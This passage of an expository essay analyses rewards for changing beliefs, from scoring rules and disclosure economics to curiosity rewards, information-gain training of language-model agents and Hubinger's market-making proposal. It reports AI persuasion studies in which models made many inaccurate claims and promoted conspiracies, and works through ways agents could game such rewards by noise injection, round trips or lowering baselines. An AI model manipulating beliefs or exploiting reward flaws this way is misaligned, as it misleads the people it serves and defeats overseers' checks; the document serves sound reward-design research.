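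The buyer could instead make one payment at the end, based on a valid measure of the distance between the first belief and the last. That payment is never negative and a round trip earns nothing, but the second and third rows of the table don't change. The geologist still earns nothing for the honest answer and up to 1.88 bits for a misleading one. No formula that uses only the company's beliefs can distinguish a justified 94% from an unjustified one. Market scoring rules make that distinction by using a telescoping payment built from scores on the real outcome.

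### Reading silence sceptically

A company that cannot wait for an outcome can read the evidence more skeptically. In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) considers a seller of boxes that hold up to 100 apples. The seller may say as little as he likes but may not lie. If he says a box contains at least six apples, a careful buyer concludes it contains exactly six, because a seller with seven could have said "at least seven" and charged more. If he says nothing, the buyer concludes the box is empty. Buyers therefore assume the worst quality consistent with the seller's statement, and the seller does best to state the exact number.

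Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reaches a similar result for a salesman who can conceal any of several pieces of data but cannot misreport them. When communication costs nothing and the customer can tell that something is missing, the customer adopts what Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism", and the salesman discloses everything.

Both sellers want to push the buyer in a known direction, so the buyer knows which kind of facts they would hide. An agent paid for moving the company's belief in either direction has no such preference. The company can still use Grossman's reasoning, but it has to assume that the missing results are the ones that would bring its belief closest to where it started, since such an agent would want to hide those. If it knows the geologist ran six tests and it sees only three positives, it assumes the other three were negative and stays at 20%. A geologist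 with four positives and two negatives then has a reason to show at least all four positives, because that takes the company to 80%, the same belief the full set would produce.

This reading also prevents round trips. Each new result can only rule out some of the ways the missing ones might cancel it, so the company's belief either moves away from its starting point or stays still. The drawback is that the company updates slowly. The first three positive results don't change a sceptical company's belief at all, even when the geologist is honest and just hasn't finished the other three tests.

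Scepticism depends on the company knowing what evidence exists. Suppose a geologist wants the estimate of oil to be high, and the company thinks there is only an even chance that the geologist ran the original test. If the geologist stays silent after a negative result, the probability of silence is 0.84, which is 0.5 for no test plus 0.34 for a negative one. The chance of oil given silence is then 0.12 / 0.84, or 14%. It would be 6% if the company were sure that the test took place. The geologist therefore benefits from hiding a negative result, because the company can't distinguish it from no test. An agent who can run any number of tests in private has the same advantage, because the company never learns how many results are missing.

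The evidence must also be easy to convey and to check. Grossman gives the example of a doctor who could explain his contribution to the study of ulcers only by giving the patient four years of medical training. The doctor could claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, but the patient could not verify this, and so could infer little from the doctor's silence about his research. For products whose quality is hard to verify, Grossman turns to warranties, which compensate the buyer if the product breaks down. Buyers infer low quality when a seller offers less than full cover, much as they do when a seller stays silent about evidence they could check. The warranty works because it depends on an outcome that both sides can observe, so it does not help a buyer whose question will never be settled.

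### A test for excess movement

A buyer may also be able to notice the manipulation by examining the record of its own beliefs. Augenblick and Rabin turn the average equality between a Bayesian's squared movements and the fall in p(1 − p) into a test that requires no judgement about the evidence itself. For a move from belief p to belief p′, the movement minus the fall in uncertainty is

(p′ − p)² − [p(1 − p) − p′(1 − p′)] = (2p − 1)(p − p′)

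This excess is positive when a belief moves towards 50% and negative when it moves away. A Bayesian's beliefs move by zero on average, so the positive and negative excesses cancel over time. When the company's probability goes from 50% to 90% and back, it moves by a total of 0.32 but ends no less uncertain, so the excess is 0.32. Each further round trip adds another 0.32.

A single series of beliefs can expose the problem, but only after a while. A Bayesian who starts at 50% has an expected total movement of at most 0.25. The total can exceed 5 at most 5% of the time, since otherwise the average would be above 0.25. The company passes this limit on its sixteenth round trip. Augenblick and Rabin lower the limit to 2.69 by also bounding how much the total can vary, and the company passes that on its ninth trip. By then the geologist has earned 2.88, more than eleven times the pay for full disclosure.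 Their simulations suggest that the true limit is nearer 1.31, which the company would pass on its fifth trip.

A buyer who consults the same agent on many questions can do better by testing whether the average excess differs from zero. Augenblick and Rabin advise using this test only when the total movement in the data is at least 3. Ten questions with one round trip each would be enough.

A test that finds excess movement doesn't show who caused it. Augenblick and Rabin find that beliefs move too much when people overreact to new signals or underweight their priors. Real forecasters' beliefs tend to move too much anyway, so a buyer would need to know how much excess movement is normal for its own forecasts before accusing an adviser. The same biases also make a predictor easier to exploit. *Base-Rate Neglect* (Benjamin, Bodoh-Creed and Rabin, 2019) models people who underweight their priors.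 Their beliefs follow the most recent signals, so an agent can move them back and forth by choosing what they see next. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) reports that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in data from betting and financial markets. An agent paid for movement therefore has another reason to split evidence into weaker pieces.

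A more important limitation here is that the test is much better at catching round trips than false certainty. If a false report takes the company straight from 50% to 99%, the movement and the fall in uncertainty are both 0.24, so the excess is zero. The formula gives zero for any single move from 50%, whether the evidence was sound or invented. An agent who repeatedly pushes opinions further in the direction they already lean would produce too little movement, but Augenblick and Rabin show that a single series can never prove that movement was too low, because a Bayesian may have received a run of unsurprising news.

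### People as predictors

Experiments with language models show how human predictors respond to an agent built to change their beliefs. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked with one of 19 models instructed to argue for a given side, and then rated it again. The statements covered 707 issues, and the conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers measured persuasion against a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

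One of the study's training methods comes close to rewarding an agent for changing beliefs. The researchers used 56,283 earlier conversations to train a reward model to predict how persuasive a conversation will be. At each turn, the model being tested wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted effect. On two open models from the Llama family, this raised persuasion by 2.3 percentage points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. The smaller Llama model's persuasive effect rose from about 6 points to about 9, matching that of a much larger commercial model. For models that their developers had already trained heavily, the gain was only 0.6 points on average. Training a model to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations had no clear effect on persuasion and made its claims more accurate.

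The reward model reduced accuracy only slightly, but the loss was larger in the most persuasive combinations of model, prompt and training. The researchers estimate that these combinations moved opinion by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average condition. The models made 22 checkable claims per conversation rather than 6, and 30% of the claims were inaccurate rather than 16%. The false claims don't seem to have been what persuaded people, since one model told to use fabricated information made more of them but was no more persuasive. The models persuaded people by making many claims, and the reward didn't penalise inaccurate ones.

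The setup differs from the geologist's in two ways. The participants reported how much they agreed with a policy, rather than a probability that an outcome could prove wrong. And each model had a fixed side to argue, so it could not have gained by reversing itself.

A follow-up study supports the explanation that AI persuades by making many claims. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with several groups of human persuaders, including 56 elite debaters who had researched the issues in advance and could win cash bonuses. The AI systems beat the debaters by 4.6 points. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and message length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and did no better than debaters given extra coaching. Across the 13 conditions they compared, the number of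 claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasion, and the number of accurate claims explained 75%. People who heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had lied (correlation 0.05).

When the researchers contacted participants again after a median of ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A buyer who settles the payment immediately after the conversation would therefore pay mostly for a change that doesn't last. Waiting some months before measuring the belief would reduce how much the buyer pays for temporary changes, but it would not show whether the lasting change made the belief more accurate.

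Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, come closest to observing an AI move people's beliefs one way and then back. Their 3,996 American participants each discussed a conspiracy theory that they were unsure about. A version of GPT-4o without its safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points on average when it argued for the theory, and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against. People who had heard the case for the theory then had a second conversation, in which the AI corrected its false claims, and their belief dropped by 19.2 points, to below where it had started. In a second experiment with the ordinary version of GPT-4o, one participant's confidence that the government spreads chemtrails to control behaviour went from 49% to 99% and then to 10%. If the reward were the squared change in belief, those two moves would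 earn 1.04, about four times the expected reward for full disclosure from 49%. But the correction began by telling people that the AI had misled them, and nobody tried to change their beliefs back again. The experiments therefore show that one reversal is easy, but not how soon people would stop listening if the reversals continued.

Costello and colleagues also tested something like a rule that the agent may use only genuine evidence, by instructing GPT-4o to argue with accurate information alone. The model then raised belief in a conspiracy by 4.6 points, down from 11.9, but still lowered belief by about 11. Part of the drop came from the roughly 15% of conversations in which the model didn't really argue for the theory. In the rest, it still raised belief by picking out suggestive facts and omitting their context. Banning false statements thus prevented much of the damage, but not the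 kind that the geologist does with real test results.

Grossman's buyers would have discounted such a source. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, examined whether people do. Participants answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an adviser. In the first four discussions, some participants had an AI adviser that always argued for the right answer, and others had one that always argued for the wrong answer. When participants saw the correct answer after each discussion, they went on to trust the accurate adviser 67% of the time and the inaccurate one 21% of the time. When they did not see it, the accurate adviser persuaded them 38% of the time and the inaccurate one 48%. Participants learned to be sceptical only when they were shown the correct answers. A buyer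 who pays for belief change because the outcome will never be known cannot learn scepticism this way.

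## Surprise and information gain as rewards for exploration

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. If rewards are rare, it may never encounter one to learn from. Researchers often add a second reward, called an intrinsic or curiosity reward, for reaching observations that a predictive model gets wrong or learns from. Here the predictor is a model inside the agent or beside it, and that model's own beliefs often determine the reward. Although the agent has no client to mislead, it can still collect reward without learning anything useful by finding or creating observations that the model never learns to predict.

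In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) placed an agent in a virtual maze of nine rooms and at first rewarded it only for reaching the last one. The agent did not find that room in any trial, but when they added a curiosity reward, it typically learned to reach the room every time.

### Paying for prediction errors

The reward that Burda and colleagues used is the surprise of the next observation:

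reward = −log p(φ(next observation) | current observation, action)

Here φ is a function that condenses an image into a short list of numbers. In practice their model predicted those numbers directly, and the reward was the squared distance between the predicted and actual numbers. The model trains on everything the agent sees, so familiar places become predictable and stop yielding reward, which gives the agent a reason to move on.

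Burda and colleagues trained agents on this reward alone in 54 environments, most of them video games. In 75% of the Atari games, the better version of the agent scored more points than one that acted at random, although it was not trained on the score. In a few games the curious agent did worse than the random one. Another agent got through 11 levels of Super Mario Bros. When two curious players faced each other at Pong, their rallies grew so long that the game's emulator malfunctioned. Burda and colleagues suggest that curiosity works well in games because designers make them so that players see new things as they progress.

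Now suppose the maze contains a television that shows one of eight equally likely pictures each time the agent presses a button. Every press brings 3 bits of surprise, and training cannot reduce that. The maze's rooms give less reward on each visit, so the television eventually gives the most and the agent stays in front of it. This is the simplest form of noise injection. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces the problem to 1991, when the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber first proposed prediction error as a reward and soon encountered the problem himself.

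Burda and colleagues had not seen the problem in their games, so they added a television to the maze, along with an action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically, though some agents eventually learned to reach the last room consistently. One of the two agents they tested used a φ that learns to keep only what the agent's actions affect, which should filter out flickering in the background. This didn't help because the agent's own actions changed the channel.

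Burda and colleagues point out that a model makes the same permanent errors even on a predictable scene if it is too simple for that scene or lacks information about what causes it.

### Paying for improvement

Schmidhuber's answer was to reward the model's improvement instead of its error:

learning progress = error of the old model − error of the updated model, on the same data

The agent gets no reward for looking at a blank wall, which the old and updated models both predict perfectly, and soon gets none for random pictures, which both predict equally badly. It gets the most reward from patterns it is still learning. *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008) measures the improvement by how much shorter a description of past observations becomes, and argues that data are interesting only while the observer is still discovering their regularity. Schmidhuber (2010) separates the system that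 learns to predict from the one that chooses actions, and rewards the second for the improvement of the first.

Information gain is another way to measure improvement. In 1956 the statistician Dennis Lindley proposed valuing an experiment by the amount it should reduce entropy:

expected information gain = H(prior) − E[H(posterior)] = E[KL(posterior ‖ prior)]

Here H is entropy, KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence and E is the average over the possible results. In 2016 Houthooft and colleagues applied this to neural networks in a method called VIME. The beliefs are about the network's weights, and each weight is represented by an approximate bell curve instead of a single number. The agent receives the ordinary reward plus a multiple of the divergence between the curves after an observation and those before it.

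A simpler television, which displays one of two pictures at random, illustrates how surprise and information gain diverge. The model initially treats every possible frequency of the first picture as equally likely. The table assumes that the two pictures have come up equally often so far.

| Pictures seen so far | Surprise of the next one | Information gain from it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 bit | 0.28 bits |
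| 10 | 1 bit | 0.058 bits |
| 100 | 1 bit | 0.0070 bits |
| 1,000 | 1 bit | 0.0007 bits |

### Why an ideal information seeker ignores noise

*Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the general relation behind the table. Let O be the next observation, Z the hidden state of the world and h the history so far:

H(O | h) = E[H(O | Z, h)] + I(O; Z | h)

The left side is the surprise the agent should expect. The right side splits it into noise and expected information gain, as with the company's seismic test. Almost all the surprise in front of a familiar television is noise, whereas much of the surprise in an unexplored corridor is expected information gain.

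Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter used this distinction in 2013 to compare idealised knowledge-seeking agents. Each agent has a prior over a list of possible environments, updates it exactly by Bayes' rule and plans perfectly. An entropy-seeking agent maximises the left side of the equation, while an information-seeking agent maximises only the last term. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that the two agents maximise the same quantity in a deterministic environment, where the noise term is zero. In a random environment, the noise distracts the entropy-seeking agent from finding out which environment it is in.

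The information-seeking agent ignores the noise because a coin toss with the same chance of heads in every environment on the list leaves the posterior equal to the prior. Its expected total reward is also limited, because the expected gains add up to the entropy of the prior minus the expected entropy of the final posterior. An agent working out which of 16 equally likely environments it is in can therefore expect at most 4 bits, however long it runs. An entropy-seeking agent can earn 4 bits from four presses of the two-picture television and keep earning more with further presses.

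In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) work out how an agent with these rewards would use a small machine. The machine's alarm may ring once, at a time the agent doesn't know, or never. The agent's first action commits it permanently to one of two modes. In inspection mode, it learns immediately whether the alarm will ring, but a display of random digits and colours stays off. In play mode, the display stays on, but the agent gets no advance notice of the alarm. At each display step, an agent rewarded for surprise expects 1 bit in play mode and nothing in inspection mode. Every policy that maximises discounted surprise therefore skips the inspection, however little the agent discounts later rewards.

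An agent rewarded for information gain always inspects if it discounts later rewards even slightly. Without a discount it has no preference, because an alarm that is going to ring eventually does, and the two modes both total 2 bits. However, an agent that skipped the inspection can never rule out that a silent alarm will still ring.

The protection also depends on how belief change is measured. Orseau and colleagues proposed absolute distance as one possible reward for their agents. Viteri and colleagues test it on 16 equally likely worlds, each described by four yes-or-no facts. One action reveals all four facts at once, while another reveals three of them one at a time but never the fourth.

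| Reward | All four facts at once | Three facts, one at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 4 bits | 3 bits |
| Sum of squared changes | 0.94 | 0.44 |
| Sum of absolute changes | 1.88 | 3 |

When reward is measured by absolute distance, the agent gets more of it for learning less. The expert who split up evidence under this measure still gave the buyer the full answer, but here the agent never learns the fourth fact.

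### Where the protection fails

Information gain ignores noise only if the predictor is trying to learn something fixed. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* describes an agent "camping on a toy", where the toy is a fair die. If the hidden state Z includes which face is up, the agent is fully uncertain before each throw and fully certain after looking. Each throw therefore earns a reward of ln 6 nats, about 2.6 bits, and the agent can manufacture new uncertainty by throwing again. If Z included only whether the die is fair, the throws would soon stop earning reward.

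The model must also be able to represent the truth and update correctly. Suppose the two-picture television shows its pictures at fixed frequencies, but the model wrongly assumes that the frequencies keep changing and so relies on only about the last ten pictures. It never gets past the second row of the table above, and each new picture moves its beliefs by about 0.06 bits. After 1,000 pictures it has registered nearly 60 bits of information gain, while the correct model would have registered fewer than 5. Neural networks only approximate Bayes' rule, and their weights can likewise keep shifting in response to noise.

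Real systems lack another safeguard of the ideal agent, which chooses its actions using the same beliefs that determine its reward. The ideal agent can't know in advance which way the evidence will point, so it can't arrange reversals for its own gain, as the geologist did with test results. In practice, one network usually chooses the actions and another makes the predictions. The first may learn where the second keeps failing or what it tends to forget, while the second never learns this. This gives the agent an advantage over its predictor much like the geologist's over the oil company.

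Learning progress has its own weakness. In *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting*, the software researcher Moshe Looks (2010) argues that compression progress can reward things nobody would find interesting, crediting the point to Rayhawk. A pseudorandom string looks like noise, but a short program produces it from a starting number called the seed. A compressor with limited computing power can't work out the seed, so it has to store the whole string. If the agent then obtains the seed, a million-bit string shrinks to perhaps a few hundred bits, and the agent earns almost a million bits of progress for learning one arbitrary number. An agent that could generate such strings could presumably hide the seed from its compressor and reveal it later, repeatedly.

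Viteri and colleagues show why nothing in the formula stops this. Let C(m, h) be the length of the shortest description of history h using model m. The reward at step t is

C(old model, history up to t) − C(new model, history up to t)

Both terms use the same history, but that history grows before the next reward. New data can make the description much longer without penalty to the agent, which is then rewarded when the model shortens it. The rewards therefore don't cancel as telescoping rewards do. In one of their examples, every policy receives unlimited total reward, whatever it learns about the world. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, are still working on the related problem of how far an agent can identify in advance the data that will allow more progress.

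### Hypotheses that surprise a language model

Language models have made it possible to apply these rewards to questions written in ordinary words. *AutoDiscovery* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) presents a system, also known as AutoDS, that searches a dataset for surprising findings without a research question from a human. A language model proposes a hypothesis, writes and runs code to test it, and analyses the result. The system then rewards hypotheses whose results changed the model's beliefs.

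To measure the model's belief, the system asks it n times whether the hypothesis is true, first without the test result and then with it. If k of the first answers and k′ of the second are "true", its beliefs about how likely the hypothesis is to hold are

prior = Beta(1 + k, 1 + n − k)

posterior = Beta(1 + k + k′, 1 + (n − k) + (n − k′))

A Beta distribution is a standard way to describe uncertainty about a probability. It has two parameters, and its average is the first divided by their sum. Suppose the model answers "true" 8 times out of 10 before the test and once out of 10 after it. Its average belief falls from 75% to 45%, and the information gain is 3.5 bits. The search uses a simpler reward, which is 1 if the average belief crosses 50% and 0 otherwise, much like Grace's fixed payment for a change of mind.

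Agarwal and colleagues gave the system 500 hypotheses to test on each of 21 datasets from fields such as biology and economics. Their search method, which returns to lines of inquiry that have produced surprises, found 5–29% more surprising results than other ways of searching. People with master's degrees or doctorates in science and engineering then reviewed 1,620 hypotheses. They found 67% of those from the belief-change reward surprising, compared with 11% of those from a reward based on asking the model whether it was surprised. But they rated the belief-change hypotheses no more interesting or useful than those from the other rewards.

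The reward depends on the model's own later belief, so a faulty experiment that contradicts a true hypothesis would earn as much reward as a real discovery. Agarwal and colleagues checked 175 experiments on one dataset and judged 98% to be valid and correctly coded, so crude errors probably don't explain most surprises. Coincidences in the data are harder to rule out when a system tests hundreds of hypotheses and rewards unexpected results.

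The system could also be rewarded repeatedly for one finding. It measures the prior from the wording of the hypothesis alone, without earlier results, so a reworded version of an old hypothesis can score as surprising again. The researchers count only distinct findings, but they remove duplicates after the search has ended, so a repeated finding could still earn rewards during the search, as the noisy television does. They reduce this risk by instructing the model to propose independent experiments.

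### Rewards settled by a known answer

When the trainer already knows the answer, the reward can depend on whether the predictor moved towards it. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Information Gain-based Policy Optimization*, train language models to answer questions by searching the web over several turns. The usual reward depends only on the final answer. If all the attempts at a question fail, they earn the same reward and the model learns nothing from comparing them. The new method, IGPO, also rewards each search turn:

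reward for turn t = log π(a | q, turns 1 to t) − log π(a | q, turns 1 to t − 1)

Here q is the question, a is the recorded answer and π is the probability the search agent itself gives to that answer. The logarithm is an average over the answer's tokens (the word fragments a language model reads and writes), so that long and short answers are comparable. The final turn earns a separate reward for the overlap between the agent's answer and the recorded one.

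With a 7-billion-parameter model, IGPO averaged 60.2 on seven question-answering datasets, compared with 53.5 for training on the information-gain reward alone and 51.9 for training on the final answer alone. Wang, Dai and colleagues take the 53.5 result as evidence that agents do not exploit the information-gain reward. It shows that training on that reward alone still produces correct answers, but a score for final answers would not reveal whether an agent took detours that earned extra reward. For more direct evidence about the quality of the intermediate steps, the researchers removed the final answers from successful attempts and gave the remaining text to another model, which could work out the answer 92% of the time with IGPO and 89% without it.

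When a reward is based on a known answer, errors in the recorded answer make the reward wrong too. In one training question, the agent had to find who wrote *Childhood*, a title that several authors have used. It found Nathalie Sarraute, who did write a book of that name, but received a reward of −0.81 because the dataset listed someone else. IGPO did worse than training on final answers on about 3.6% of test questions, and Wang, Dai and colleagues identify ambiguous questions like this one as the main cause.

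The next word of a text can also serve as the known answer, which makes training data almost unlimited. In *RLP* (2025), Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues have a model write a short passage of reasoning before it predicts the next token. The reward compares two forecasts of the token that actually follows:

reward = log p(next token | text, reasoning) − log p̄(next token | text)

The second forecast, p̄, comes from a running average of earlier versions of the model, without any reasoning. If the reasoning raises the probability of the correct token from 10% to 40%, the reward is 2 bits. On average, the reward equals the reduction in the model's log loss, so misleading reasoning receives a negative reward.

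This training raised a 1.7-billion-parameter model's average score on mathematics and science tests from 30.3 to 36.0. Ordinary training on the same text raised it to only 30.9. Writing out reasoning takes extra computation, but Hatamizadeh and colleagues report that the advantage remained when they gave the ordinary method 35 times as much data to compensate. A 12-billion-parameter model went from 42.8 to 61.3.

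Work from 2026 varies which model serves as the predictor and how changes in its beliefs are used. *CIGPO* (2026) uses almost the same reward as IGPO but calculates it with a frozen reference model, so the measure doesn't change as the agent trains. In *TIPS*, Xie and colleagues use a separate teacher model and report an 11.8% improvement in exactly correct answers over a standard method that rewards only the outcome. *Information Gain-based Rollout Policy Optimization* (2026) uses the rise in the answer's probability to decide which unfinished searches deserve more attempts. The benefit can be small. *IG-Search* (2026), which rewards individual search queries for their information gain, beat the strongest competing method that rewards whole attempts by 1.6 percentage points.

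Some tasks have no recorded answers for their intermediate steps. *InfoPO* (2026) trains agents to question users whose requests leave out necessary details. It recalculates the probabilities of the agent's next action with the user's reply hidden, then rewards the turn according to how much the reply changed them. Because this reward depends on the agent's own behaviour, an agent could in principle ask the user to pick a number from one to ten, let the number decide its next step, and earn up to 3.3 bits without learning anything about the task. InfoPO limits such incentives by combining this reward with one for completing the task.

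*Hierarchical Belief Modeling for Zero-Shot Opponent Adaptation in Partially Observable Multi-Agent Navigation* (2026) rewards an agent for reducing the entropy of its beliefs about the game's hidden settings and the locations of relics. The agent plays a series of matches, and the weight on this reward declines from match to match so that the agent explores in the early matches and uses what it has learned in the later ones.

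| Method | Predictor | What settles the payment |
|---|---|---|
| *AutoDiscovery* | Language model judging a hypothesis | Its own later belief |
| *InfoPO* | The agent's probabilities for its next action | The same probabilities after the user's reply |
| *Hierarchical Belief Modeling* | The agent's beliefs about the game | Its own later belief |
| *Information Gain-based Policy Optimization* | The search agent | The recorded answer |
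| *CIGPO* | Frozen reference model | The recorded answer |
| *TIPS* | Teacher model | The correct answer |
| *RLP* | Language model | The next token of the text |

If the correct answer is known, a reward based on the probability the model gives that answer penalises convincing falsehoods. A reward for reducing entropy does not reliably do so. *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward* (2026) points out that a misleading document can raise the model's entropy, which makes the measured gain negative. But a convincing falsehood can lower the entropy and earn a reward, as the geologist's selected results did.

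### Lowering the baseline first

Even when the correct answer is known, rewarding an agent for raising a predictor's forecast of that answer might encourage it to lower the forecast first. A search agent could write something misleading in its first turn, making the correct answer seem unlikely, and then earn a larger reward for finding it. Whether this increases the agent's total reward depends on how the training method treats drops in the forecast. The argument that follows is inferred from the reward formulas, not from experiments.

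In 1999 Ng, Harada and Russell studied how to add intermediate rewards without changing which behaviour is best. Their method, potential-based reward shaping, gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds the change in potential to the original reward:

shaped reward = original reward + γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

The discount factor γ is the value of a reward one step later relative to the same reward now. According to the summary of their result in *Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024), two reward functions related in this way have the same optimal policy. Without discounting, γ is 1 and the added terms form a telescoping sum. TIPS builds on this result and uses the teacher model to supply the potential, so its extra reward can speed up learning without changing the optimal policy.

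Suppose the potential is the logarithm of the probability of the correct answer, and this probability starts at 20%. One agent raises the probability to 80% in its first turn. Another first lowers it to 5% and then raises it to 80%.

| Payment for each turn | 20% → 80% | 20% → 5% → 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Plain difference | 2 bits | −2 + 4 = 2 bits |
| Plain difference, but falls count as zero | 2 bits | 0 + 4 = 4 bits |
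| Plain difference, second turn discounted by 10% | 2 bits | −2 + 3.6 = 1.6 bits |

When rewards are plain differences between forecasts, the agent gains nothing by lowering the baseline, because it loses as much reward in the fall as it gains in the recovery. This holds only if the agent can't influence the first forecast. In IGPO it can't, because that forecast uses only the question.

Clipping each turn's reward at zero doubles the second agent's total, and repeating the detour would increase it further. A limit on both gains and losses can also be exploited if the agent can choose how fast the forecast moves. Suppose no turn can earn or lose more than 1 bit. A sudden fall from 20% to 5% loses 1 bit, and a gradual recovery through 10%, 20% and 40% to 80% earns 4, for a total of 3 bits. Climbing gradually from 20% to 80% without the detour earns only 2. The clipping in IGPO and its successor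 *A²TGPO* (2026) instead limits how far one update can change the agent's behaviour and does not change the reward.

Discounting makes lowering the baseline less attractive, because the fall comes first and counts in full, but it rewards raising the forecast and then letting it fall. An agent that takes the forecast from 20% to 80% and lets it drop back to 20% gains 2 − 1.8 = 0.2 bits, even though the forecast ends where it began. Viteri and colleagues show that a discounted sum of plain differences in effect rewards the agent for keeping the score high over time. This encourages early action, which is why their information-seeking agent inspects the alarm machine at once. The declining weights in *Hierarchical Belief Modeling* have a similar effect from match to match. If the weights rose over time, lowering the baseline early would increase the total reward. The extra γ in the formula of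 Ng and colleagues removes these distortions.

Normalising can make detours rewarding again by changing the value of an extra turn. IGPO takes all the turn rewards from a group of attempts at the same question, subtracts their average and divides by their standard deviation. The raw rewards for a fall in the forecast and a matching recovery still cancel, but IGPO subtracts the average once for each of the two extra turns. This lowers the agent's total reward if the average turn raises the forecast, but increases it if the average turn lowers the forecast, as might happen on a hard or ambiguous question. With an average of −0.5 bits and a standard deviation of 1 bit, a two-turn detour that achieves nothing earns an extra 1.0 in normalised reward.

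CIGPO credits each search turn only with its own gain. A turn that lowers the forecast therefore gets no credit when later turns raise it again, as with the myopic agents that Hubinger required. The drawback is that the agent also has no incentive to take a step that briefly lowers the forecast but leads to a better source.

An agent might also lower the baseline during training by becoming worse at predicting without help. In RLP, this would give no passage of reasoning an advantage. The method reinforces a passage only if it earns more than other passages written for the same text, and they all share the same baseline, so it cancels out of the comparison. The baseline could still get worse, because it slowly follows the model. Hatamizadeh and colleagues write that they made it lag behind the model partly to reduce reward hacking, the exploitation of flaws in a reward. A worse baseline could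 raise the reported information gain, so the improved test scores are better evidence that the reasoning helps.

AutoDiscovery has no such protection, because its reward is never negative and the system that earns it also writes the hypotheses. The system can word a hypothesis so that the model starts with a false belief, which carries no penalty, and then collect the reward when the data correct it. Agarwal and colleagues found that more of the surprises shifted the model from belief to disbelief in a hypothesis than the reverse. This may only mean that the model overrates plausible ideas, but such wording would produce the same pattern.

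## Training one model to shift another's forecast of human judgment

A recorded answer can settle rewards only for questions somebody has already answered. For other questions, a trainer could use a human's judgment, but an agent rewarded for moving that judgment has the same incentives as the geologist. Evan Hubinger's 2020 proposal, *AI safety via market making*, instead rewards the agent for moving a forecast of what the human will think after hearing all the arguments. It is the most detailed plan so far for training AI systems on a reward for belief change.

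### The training loop

The scheme uses two models. M is the predictor, and Adv, short for adversary, is the agent that M's forecasts pay. For a yes-or-no question, training goes as follows:

1. M reads the question and any arguments so far, and forecasts the probability that the human will finally give to "yes".
2. Adv, which can query M, writes the argument that it expects to move this forecast furthest in either direction.
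3. The argument joins the transcript and M forecasts again. The models continue until the forecast stops moving or they reach a set number of rounds.
4. The human reads the transcript and gives a final probability, h.

If pₜ is M's forecast in round t, the losses for that round are

loss of M = −h log pₜ − (1 − h) log(1 − pₜ)

loss of Adv = −|pₜ₊₁ − pₜ|

Training lowers both losses, so Adv's reward is the absolute change in the forecast. There is no next forecast after the last round, so h can be used instead. M's loss is the logarithmic scoring rule with the human's final probability in place of a real outcome, and it is lowest when pₜ equals h. If M thinks the human is equally likely to end at 50% or 90%, its best forecast is the average, 70%. Since M's loss depends on the human's later belief and Adv's depends on M's later forecast, the truth affects the losses only through its influence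 on the human.

Using a forecast removes the reward for the kind of round trip that made the geologist rich. Suppose a misleading argument would move the human from 50% to 90%, and a rebuttal would move the human back. An agent rewarded for moving the human's current belief earns 0.4 for the argument and another 0.4 for the rebuttal. But if M has learned that the rebuttal always follows, its forecast stays at 50% throughout, and Adv earns nothing for either.

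After training, the developers keep M and throw Adv away. M can answer new questions directly, without anyone writing out the arguments. Hubinger argues that Adv is unlikely to be useful by then because its objective is so unstable. M keeps learning to anticipate whatever shifted its forecast before, so Adv has to keep changing what it writes. For questions without a yes-or-no answer, M would forecast a probability distribution over the texts that the human might write.

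### Why a stable forecast should reflect every argument

Hubinger starts with a prediction market in which a trader can also change the probability of the event. If the price is p and the trader can move the probability to q, each dollar spent on "yes" shares earns an expected profit of (q − p)/p when q is higher than p, and each dollar spent on "no" shares earns an expected profit of (p − q)/(1 − p) when q is lower. The profit grows with the distance from p in both directions. So if the price is stable while such traders are active, it presumably already accounts for anything they could do.

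*AI safety via market making* replaces the trader's actions with arguments and the event with the human's final belief. If Adv can find no argument that would move M's forecast, M must be reporting what the human would conclude after hearing every argument Adv could find, including those it never wrote. Hubinger compares this with debate, an older proposal in which two models argue for opposing answers before a human judge. Adv can argue for any position that would move the forecast, whereas a debate presents the best case for only two.

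M also has to extend this to questions that need more argument than any that training included. One commenter imagined asking an educated person in 1690 whether liberal democracy is a good idea, a question people have argued over for centuries. If every training run stopped after the same number of rounds, M might learn to forecast the human's opinion at that point, however unsettled it was. Hubinger replied that he would stop only when the forecast converged, but that nobody knows enough about how neural networks generalise to say what M would do with a question that needed much more argument.

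### Keeping the adversary myopic

Hubinger answers the splitting objection by requiring Adv to be myopic, so the scheme depends on Adv really being so. A myopic Adv should reveal at once everything that pushes the forecast in its chosen direction, and leave the case for the other side to the next round.

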